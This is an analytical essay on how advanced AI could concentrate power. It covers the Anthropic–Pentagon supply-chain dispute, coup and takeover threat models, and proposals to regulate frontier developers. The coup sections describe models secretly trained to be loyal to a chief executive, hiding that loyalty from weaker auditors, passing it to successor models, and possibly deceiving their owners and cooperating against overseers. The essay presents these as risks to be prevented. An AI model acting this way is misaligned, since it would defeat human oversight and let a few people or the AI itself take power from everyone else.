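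Anthropic sued in two federal courts on 9 March because the department had acted under two laws, and only the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under one of them. By April, a California judge had blocked plans for a wider government ban, but the D.C. Circuit had declined to suspend the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

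The California judge ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that the judge found no credible threat behind the designation and considered it retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government's position in the contract talks. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that the judge also barred the administration from enforcing rules meant to cut Anthropic off from the federal government. A week later, a Pentagon official insisted that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026).

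On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. The majority did not think the department had acted because of the company's support for more AI regulation. The two courts saw the government's motive differently, although they ruled on separate designations.

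The law behind the September ruling, passed in 2018, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone will sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product to spy on its users or disrupt its use. That covers a supplier that hides a flaw in its equipment. Anthropic had been open about its restrictions, but the majority held that they posed such a risk too. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the department had also argued about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way abroad, which left the department unsure that Claude would work when needed.

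*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority said the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance the competing risks. The trade association CCIA called the decision troubling because it widens what counts as a supply chain risk (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling lets the government punish any US company that refuses a Pentagon demand (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

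The Pentagon objected to the model's owner, not its capabilities. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported in May that government lawyers argued Anthropic might cut the military off at any time because of its "ideological" views, while the administration was looking for ways to adopt Anthropic's Mythos model. The same objection would apply to any other supplier that kept a veto over military uses. A citizen who fears surveillance might distrust the Pentagon for the same reason the Pentagon distrusts Anthropic, since both want the final say over what a powerful model may do.

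Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favors, even when others resist. By that definition, neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic had enough power over the other. The Pentagon could exclude Claude but could not get it on the Pentagon's terms, and Anthropic could keep its own terms only by losing the Pentagon's business.

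### How a small group could seize power with AI

The case for fearing any owner of superhuman AI starts with the risk that a small group could use it to seize power. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe this as a close parallel to AI takeover, in which a superhuman AI with its own goals seizes power. They consider the two risks comparably important, but coups much more neglected. A coup in the country that leads in AI could also be the best first step for someone who wanted to rule the world.

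Their full report, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), explains how this could happen through three risk factors.

**AI that obeys one leader.** More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, sometimes with only a few battalions, because the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Those plotters still had to persuade soldiers to join them, which a leader whose AI had replaced the soldiers would not have to do. Forethought does not expect developers to make AI blindly obedient by default, but small compromises could lead to this. In one of its examples, a company trains the AI systems that do its engineering to follow any legal instruction. Some employees want ethical limits too, but managers successfully argue that these would slow the work. The systems will then carry out harmful orders that no law forbids, possibly including an order to make the next model secretly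 loyal to the chief executive.

A secretly loyal model does its normal work while serving someone else's interests. A chief executive could replace the company's researchers with obedient AI and then order it to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. That model would build the same loyalty into its successor, and a later model might design or run military systems. By the time an army tested the model it was buying, the loyalty could be several generations old and the model could be very good at hiding it. Cotra compares a state that depends on AI loyal to a company to a government run by foreign double agents.

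If everyone had equally strong AI, rival groups could stop one another from seizing power. That balance fails if one company pulls far ahead, or if a few people inside a company keep the best models for themselves. Today many employees need those models for their work. If AI takes over the research, only the top executives may still need access, and they can cite security or productivity to demand versions without safeguards or monitoring. With exclusive access, they could hack an army's robots, design weapons or plan a political campaign far better than their opponents. They could hide loyalties in AI systems that auditors with weaker AI would miss.

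All of this requires AI that is better than top human experts at the skills needed to seize power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. The first two risk factors also require governments and armies to rely on AI. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that AI was far from this level, and that it would be very difficult to build a hidden loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. Since then, AI has probably come closest to that level in hacking, with Mythos Preview. But no government has replaced its soldiers or officials with AI.

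In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon did not want a supplier to decide how military AI behaves, and a hidden loyalty would be the extreme form of that problem. Anthropic insisted on contract terms that limit what officials can do with AI, a safeguard Forethought recommends. Forethought was hopeful partly because governments cannot change such terms on their own, but the Pentagon got around them by banning Anthropic.

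### Which steps depend on the leader

The table breaks down the route through hidden loyalties into steps.

| Step | What makes it possible | What the leader has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces most of the company's researchers | Competition pushes every leading company to automate | Whether to keep people in jobs that involve oversight |
| The leader gets a model without safeguards or monitoring | Authority over employees, with security or productivity as the reason | Whether to ask for it |
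| AI researchers build a hidden loyalty into the next model | Obedient AI and few human witnesses | Whether to give the order |
| Each model passes the loyalty on to its successor | AI carries out the training | Nothing, unless the leader wants to stop |
| Governments and armies adopt the models | The company has the best product, and nobody else's AI is strong enough to check it | Whether to sell to them |
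| The AI seizes power | It controls enough military or political systems | Whether to use it |

A decent chief executive would not order a coup or have an AI made secretly loyal to them, so good character could prevent both. But a chief executive who only wants the company to work faster might still automate the research, ask for an unmonitored model and sell AI to the army. Those decisions would give the next chief executive the opportunity to do either.

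The number of people who get such an opportunity therefore matters as well as their character. If n people hold a position of this kind, one after another or at different companies, and each has an independent chance p of abusing it, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5%, the chance is 5% for one leader and 40% for ten. If choosing better leaders halved p, the chance for ten would fall to 22%. These numbers are invented, and the chances are not independent. A leader with strong rivals has less opportunity to seize power, so ten companies of similar strength could be safer than one company with no rivals. Still, the total risk can be considerable even when each leader is quite trustworthy, if enough of them have the opportunity.

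A well-meaning leader could also lose the position. OpenAI's board removed Altman for a few days, and a government could take over a company and put an official in charge. J. Robert Oppenheimer ran the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, but the US government revoked his security clearance in 1954. People who let a company build an extremely powerful system because they trust its chief executive may later find someone else in charge.

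### A chief executive who starts with good aims

A leader may change while staying in charge. The AI Futures Project scenario follows the chief executive of OpenBrain, a fictional company, who founded it to cure cancer and solve climate change. By July 2027, OpenBrain's AI does most of the company's research, and the chief executive fears that the government will panic and take control. The chief executive would now make the same choice to protect humanity's future as to stay in charge.

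The chief executive has access to an unmonitored model that never refuses a request. The chief executive uses a search for spies as a pretext to persuade a few compliant employees to grant the remaining access the plan needs. Copies of the AI then alter the training of OpenBrain's next model so that it serves the chief executive while appearing to follow the company's published rules. The plan is to secure the AI's loyalty first and decide later how to use it.

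A government oversight committee arrives some months later and takes away the chief executive's special access, but by then the new model is loyal to the chief executive. The model helps persuade the government to merge all US projects into OpenBrain's. Rival companies get permission to audit the model but find nothing, because their own AI is weaker. Eventually the president becomes a figurehead and the chief executive makes the real decisions.

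The scenario depends on four assumptions: developers can give AI the goals they intend, nobody can reliably check what goals an AI has, one company has a commanding lead, and its chief executive is hungry for power. In the story, the lead is three to six months at a time of very rapid progress. The AI Futures Project admits that the first two assumptions conflict somewhat, since a developer who cannot check an AI's goals will find it hard to know whether training gave it the right ones.

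This conflict could harm the chief executive too. An AI that loyally seizes power for its owner looks the same from the outside as one that helps its owner for now and plans to take over later, so anyone planning a coup would need to be unreasonably sure that the AI was loyal. The AI Futures Project hopes this uncertainty will deter some people, but a leader who trusts the AI by mistake, even one with good intentions, could start a coup and end up handing power to the AI.

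### Estimates and their conditions

Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at 2% to 20%, assuming people avoid an AI takeover. The figure would be higher if it included small groups seizing power this way.

A more detailed estimate comes from nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, which Forethought published in its newsletter on 26 November. It gives a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people who control it intend. To get an unconditional figure for this kind of outcome, a reader has to multiply by the chance that both assumptions hold. With an 80% chance of superintelligence this century and a 50% chance of reliable control if it arrives, for example:

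0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23 ≈ 9%

Most of the risk involves a head of government, who already commands an army and the police. The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points. nonplus rates them lower mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

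Events in 2026 support this reasoning. The US government excluded Anthropic from military work in March and cut off its best models for 18 days in June. Anthropic's size gives it little protection. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company earns 1% of world GDP, and Anthropic's annual revenue would have to grow more than fifteenfold to reach that share.

The fictional chief executive of OpenBrain avoids the government by acting before officials understand how far the company has got. The 8% figure therefore depends heavily on how much a government knows about a company's work. If AI research accelerated sharply and the company kept the results secret, officials might have only a few months to react.

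All these figures are judgments. nonplus says the ranges are wide and combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so the model adds no independent evidence. The 8% falls within the range of 2% to 20%, but the two sources measure different outcomes under different conditions. The sources are also not independent, since the AI Futures Project drew heavily on Forethought's report and thanks all three of its authors for comments. The estimates are more useful for comparing routes than for judging the size of the overall risk.

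### Changing the owner

If Google, rather than OpenAI, had trained GPT-5 in August 2025, it could have put the model into its search engine and phones, and it would have had more money and its own chips to run it on. Anthropic would have sold the same model with stricter limits on military use. A US government laboratory might have kept it secret, leaving the public to wait a few months for another company's model. An autocratic government could have used it to censor messages and watch its critics.

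These differences would have mattered to users and to critics of some governments. But GPT-5 was far too weak to let any owner rule a country that resisted, and rivals would still have surpassed it within months.

In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview had similar hacking ability. OpenAI sold its model to everyone, while Anthropic restricted access. Each company thus decided whether hospitals could protect themselves with its model, but not who governed the country.

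### Raising the capability

Now keep the owner the same and imagine OpenAI with the same directors, executives and aims at each level in the table.

| Capability | What OpenAI's leaders could do if nobody else had it | Who could still stop them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Speed up some office work and programming | Employees, rivals, courts, police and the army |
| Mythos Preview | Find thousands of software flaws before the people who depend on the software know about them | Mostly the same people, though some of their computer systems would be vulnerable |
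| AI that does nearly all AI research | Widen the company's lead and train hidden loyalties with few witnesses | Governments that notice in time, and rivals with AI almost as good |
| AI better than top human experts, in widespread use in armies and factories | Take over military systems or build new weapons | Mainly others with AI of similar strength, and safeguards that people put in place earlier |

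The leaders are no better or worse people at the bottom of the table than at the top, but far fewer people could stop them. Let p be the chance that an owner tries to seize power, and q the chance that the attempt succeeds. The risk is then:

risk = p × q

With GPT-5, the chance that a takeover attempt would succeed (q) is close to zero, so even a very untrustworthy owner adds almost nothing to the risk of a takeover. If q is one in 100,000, replacing an owner who has a 10% chance of attempting a takeover with one who has a 1% chance lowers the risk by less than one in a million. If q is 50%, the same replacement lowers the risk from 5% to 0.5%.

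As capability rises, the owner's character matters more because there is less to hold a bad owner back. Trusting a good owner also becomes riskier, since one misjudgment of a person or one change of leadership could be impossible to undo. Even people who trust the current leader therefore have reason to limit what any owner can do before AI becomes that capable.

At a high capability level, whether a company or a government owns the model could matter more than which company owns it. If a head of government replaced OpenAI's chief executive, q would probably rise, because soldiers and officials already take orders from the government and no higher authority could shut the project down. An elected leader constrained by strong courts and an independent legislature would face more resistance than an autocrat. Moving a dangerous model from a company to a government therefore prevents the chief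 executive from using it to seize power, but may make it easier for the head of government to do so.

If ten companies had the strongest AI instead of one, q would fall for each of them, but people could still lose power without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar describes a future in which elections continue and voters accept the result because they are getting richer. In that future, a handful of people decide on foreign policy and investment behind the scenes and shape what everyone else hears and believes.

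*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this loss of influence does not require anyone to seek power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to look after them. A state funded by taxes from AI companies, for example, depends less on its citizens. Institutions that keep employing people also fall behind competitors that don't. This could happen even if p were zero for every owner, because each company and government would only be trying to keep up with the others.

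## Whether rules should aim at companies or at capability levels

A rule about advanced AI can apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, to models with certain abilities, or to certain companies regardless of which models they build. Governments have tried or proposed all three. Few of these rules deal directly with concentrated power, and some could increase it.

### Compute, ability or company

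As *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes, governments and AI companies have mostly agreed that the most advanced systems need a legal category of their own. The usual definition is based on training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, secure it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

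California's SB 53, a transparency law passed in 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP, and adds a test of company size. Every developer of a model above the threshold has to publish a report when it releases the model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also have to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks.

*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains the appeal of using training compute as a threshold for regulation. Compute is fairly easy to define and check, and it correlates strongly with capability among models of the same type. A high threshold also exempts small developers, who cannot afford such large training runs. Developers know before training whether the law will apply to them.

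The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is based on capability instead. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also ban any system with even one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives the bill little chance in the current Congress.

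Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the sponsors said current models can automate research and hack into computers, another listed trait. By their description, every leading laboratory would break the law on the day it took effect. A test that all the leading models fail works as a general ban, which the sponsors may not mind, since they want to pause advanced development. But regulators couldn't use it to identify which model is unusually dangerous.

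The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, published on 29 September 2026, applies to named companies. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

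The table applies each rule to GPT-5 and to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which scored less than two points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Rule | What triggers it | GPT-5 (about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | Kimi K2.5 (about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Covered | Below the threshold |
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties for large companies | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
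| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (not law) | Any one of six traits | Open to dispute | Open to dispute |
| White House Accord | The developer's signature | Covered, because OpenAI signed | Not covered |

The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but the true figure would have to be about 50% higher for the model to cross California's threshold. OpenAI would still have duties under SB 53 if any of its other models had crossed the threshold.

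### How a fixed threshold ages

The EU threshold covers the original GPT-4, which used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but does not cover Kimi K2.5, which scores 22 points higher. The European Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but someone has to recognize the risk first.

Models slip under a fixed threshold because the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling. If it falls by a factor of c each year, a model of GPT-5's level will need less than 10²⁵ FLOP after:

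ln 6.6 ÷ ln c years

That is 21 months if the compute needed falls threefold a year, eight months if it falls 16-fold, and between five and six months if it falls 60-fold. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5.

Training runs at the frontier are also growing several-fold a year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are far from the best. Lawmakers would have to keep raising the threshold to regulate only the leading developers, but keep lowering it to catch every model with a particular ability they fear, so no single threshold can serve both aims for long.

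Caputo (2025) raised a different problem. Compute rules assume that developers will keep improving models mainly by scaling up pretraining, and Caputo saw growing evidence that they would not. OpenAI's rapid gains in pretraining during 2026 suggest otherwise, but developers can also improve models in other ways, such as reinforcement learning.

Lawmakers can plan for some of this. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, while SB 53 requires only an annual review. The AI Act also defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, without a fixed figure. This keeps the law focused on the leaders, but it could stop covering a dangerous model once better ones exist, even though that model is no less dangerous than before. The think tank wants a federal testing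 center to write a definition based on the abilities that make a model risky.

Such a definition would go out of date more slowly, but regulators would have to measure the abilities, and they can do that properly only after the developer has trained the model. The result also depends on how much effort they put into testing. With more help from people, some smaller models have matched Claude Mythos Preview at finding software flaws, so a short test could miss an ability that a longer one would reveal.

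### The case for regulating companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. A law could identify these developers by their spending on AI research, for example.

Much of a developer's safety depends on decisions it makes across all its models, such as how well it protects its weights, which employees can use a model without monitoring, and how much research it hands over to AI. A law that applies when a model goes on sale would miss an internal model such as Anthropic's "Model 2". A law that regulates the company would cover that model and would also apply to the next one without a new threshold.

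The main weakness of aiming rules at companies is that a fairly small company can build a very capable model. Moonshot is far smaller than Anthropic, but its Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5 in hacking tests. A spending threshold designed for companies the size of Anthropic would miss Moonshot by a wide margin. Once Moonshot had published the weights, regulating the company would not have helped much, because anyone could run the model or remove its safeguards. American lawmakers also have limited power over a Chinese company.

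Rules aimed at capability levels fit the danger of misuse better, since a hacking tool is equally harmful whether a rich or a poor company made it. The danger of concentrated power depends on how large a lead a developer has and who inside it can give the AI orders, so rules aimed at companies fit it better. Only a few companies are rich enough to build such a lead, so regulators could realistically monitor all of them.

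Rules aimed at companies also need to be binding. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, says that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments in the past two years. The White House Accord is voluntary too, so a signatory could do the same.

### Selling every model and obeying the law

A company could comply with the AI Act, SB 53 and the Accord and still keep the world's best model for itself. Cotra suggests two rules that would address this directly.

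One proposed rule would require a company to offer any model it uses internally for sale to anyone. Customers could then defend themselves with the same AI the developer has, and rivals could use it to speed up their own research. If the company thought a model was too dangerous to sell, it would have to stop using it too. This would remove the temptation to call a model too risky for the public and then gain a private advantage from it.

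The rule would have forced Anthropic, though, to choose between making Mythos Preview available to hackers and giving up a tool that was finding thousands of flaws for defenders. A compromise would be to let regulators approve a delay, or to require sales to vetted buyers first. Companies could also evade the rule by charging a price almost nobody could pay, limiting how much customers could use, or dividing a model into parts and calling them research tools. Even with honest pricing, the developer could run far more copies than any customer, because it controls more chips.

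Cotra's other rule would require developers to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Developers would also need internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training the models differently. Such a model would refuse a chief executive's order to hack an army's computers.

The rule would work less well against someone who can change the law, such as a head of government with a loyal legislature. It would also do little about harmful orders that no law forbids. Sometimes the law is unsettled. Two federal courts reached different conclusions about why the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic, so an AI system asked to help enforce the exclusion would have had to guess how the courts would rule.

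### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Both rules require a third party to check compliance, as Cotra acknowledges. The most developed form of third-party checking uses embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff this kind of access. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

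An outsider sees only the released models, but an evaluator embedded in the company can ask who has used an unmonitored version, compare a training run with its stated purpose, and talk to employees who have doubts. This makes it much harder for a chief executive to act with only a few people knowing.

The evaluators still depend on the company. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The heavy redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed show how much redaction can matter. The evaluators also cannot stop a training run unless a law gives someone that power. If the company's own AI is far better than theirs, they may miss a hidden loyalty in it even with full access.

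### Several suppliers, or one project

A government that buys AI from several companies is harder for any one of them to control, but only if it combines their systems carefully. Suppose each of three suppliers has an independent 5% chance of having built in a hidden loyalty. If all three systems must approve an important order, the chance that all of them are disloyal is:

0.05³ ≈ 0.01%

If the government instead gives each supplier its own part of the army to run, the chance that at least one part is disloyal is:

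1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

In practice, the chances are not independent, because companies copy one another's methods and sometimes train on one another's outputs. Cotra warns that AI systems trained in similar ways might cooperate against the people in charge of them. Having several suppliers also helps less when one is far ahead, because the others' AI is too weak to check the leader's. The benefit also depends on a government keeping its suppliers, and the Pentagon excluded one of its four over contract terms.

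The opposite approach is to merge the leading companies into a joint project. Its members would no longer have to race one another, and they would have a single set of weights to protect and more compute than any foreign rival. OpenAI spends about $50 billion a year on compute and Anthropic about $40 billion. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 16-fold a year, combining their budgets would give the project a lead about two and a half months longer than OpenAI has alone. The project could use that time for safety work without letting foreign rivals get any closer.

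However, whoever controlled the joint project would face no domestic rival with comparable AI. Suppose the leader of the joint project would be as likely to attempt to seize power as the leader of each of n separate companies. When the risks are small, merging the companies lowers the total risk only if the joint project's leader is less than n times as likely to succeed as each company leader was. If five company leaders would each have had a 2% chance of success, the joint project's leader would need to have less than a 10% chance. A chance that low seems unlikely for someone with government backing and the best AI in the country.

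Divided control could reduce this danger, for example by requiring several governments, or a legislature and a court, to each approve who gets access and what the AI may do. But a project set up during a crisis might lack these limits. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, expects partial or full nationalization, with the executive branch deciding what values the AI has and who may use it.

### Amodei's plan

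Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes to slow the leading companies without merging them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that the industry must improve its models more slowly so that work on their risks can keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed on 30 November with five principles for a law. Parekh explains that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

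- Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- The government or licensed testers would examine the models and could block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
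- Models above certain capability thresholds could not go ahead unless safety and security had improved to match.

The plan therefore uses both company and capability triggers. Amodei still opposes a general pause. He considers it infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

The waiting period is meant to slow an intelligence explosion. If a company trains a much better model every six months, a 60-day wait removes a third of the time in which the newest model could help build its successor. The effect grows as progress speeds up. A company that could train a much better model every month would still have to wait two months before using each one to improve the next, which limits the feedback loop to about six rounds a year. A company might avoid the wait by releasing many small upgrades, none of them "significantly more capable" than the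 last, so the law would have to count their combined effect.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a weaker version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will use the model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and stopped the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. Cotra's sales rule would forbid withholding those models from general release unless Anthropic also stopped using them itself.

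Giving the government the power to block training would create a new risk. In August a federal judge found that the administration had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. An administration with the same motive could block a critic's model and approve a friend's. Licensed testers independent of the administration and a quick appeal to the courts would make that harder.

### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

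David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has turned the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks had already called the alarm about AI a political ploy in September. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts the proposal for a different reason. Karpf wants regulation but doesn't want the industry to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

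The economic version of the objection does not depend on anyone's motives. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' concern that a slowdown would consolidate the power of the leading laboratories just as others are trying to catch up. Rules also cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. If complying cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its revenue, while a company with $1 billion in revenue would pay 5%.

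Limiting the rules to the frontier addresses much of this. If the law halves the leader's pace from 14 points a year to 7, and a follower eight points behind keeps improving by 14, the follower catches up in about 14 months. But the limits then apply to the follower too. The plan would help followers catch up with today's leaders but not overtake them, and in the meantime the leaders would keep their customers, revenue and chips.

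Amodei acknowledges the charge of regulatory capture and replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. A six-week delay is a disadvantage in a race this close. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors evidently didn't expect the plan to hurt the company much.

Anthropic may be sincere and still benefit, so the details of the rules matter more than its motives. Capture would be easiest if the leading companies set the thresholds themselves. A proposal in Lawfare, a legal publication, comes close to this. It describes a self-regulatory organization whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers, subject to appeals to a government supervisor and then the federal courts. The proposal relies on careful design of the organization's governance to prevent capture. That design would have to give votes to people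 outside the leading companies, or Anthropic and OpenAI could write the conditions for competing with them.

### Keeping rivals close and buying time

Competition limits the power of each developer, but it also discourages all of them from slowing down. A company that is two months ahead can spend six weeks on safety and stay in first place, but a company with a two-week lead would lose it by doing the same, unless its rivals also waited. Cotra gives this conflict as the reason not to rely on keeping several companies at the same level, which would be hard to arrange precisely anyway.

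The leader's time for safety work depends on its lead in months, but its power over others depends more on its lead in capability. A three-month lead equals 3.5 points at the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, but less than 2 points at half that pace. Slowing everyone down would therefore give the leader the same three months for safety work but a smaller advantage over its rivals. If the law also made rivals wait, the leader could take longer than three months without losing first place.

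This works only if the rivals slow down too. Amodei says the US lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months, and a series of 90-day waits could use that up if Chinese developers did not also wait. The plan combines safety talks with China and tight export controls on chips. The controls would help keep Chinese developers behind while American ones wait. For anyone outside the United States, they also make it more likely that a few American companies and the government that regulates them will keep control of the most powerful AI.
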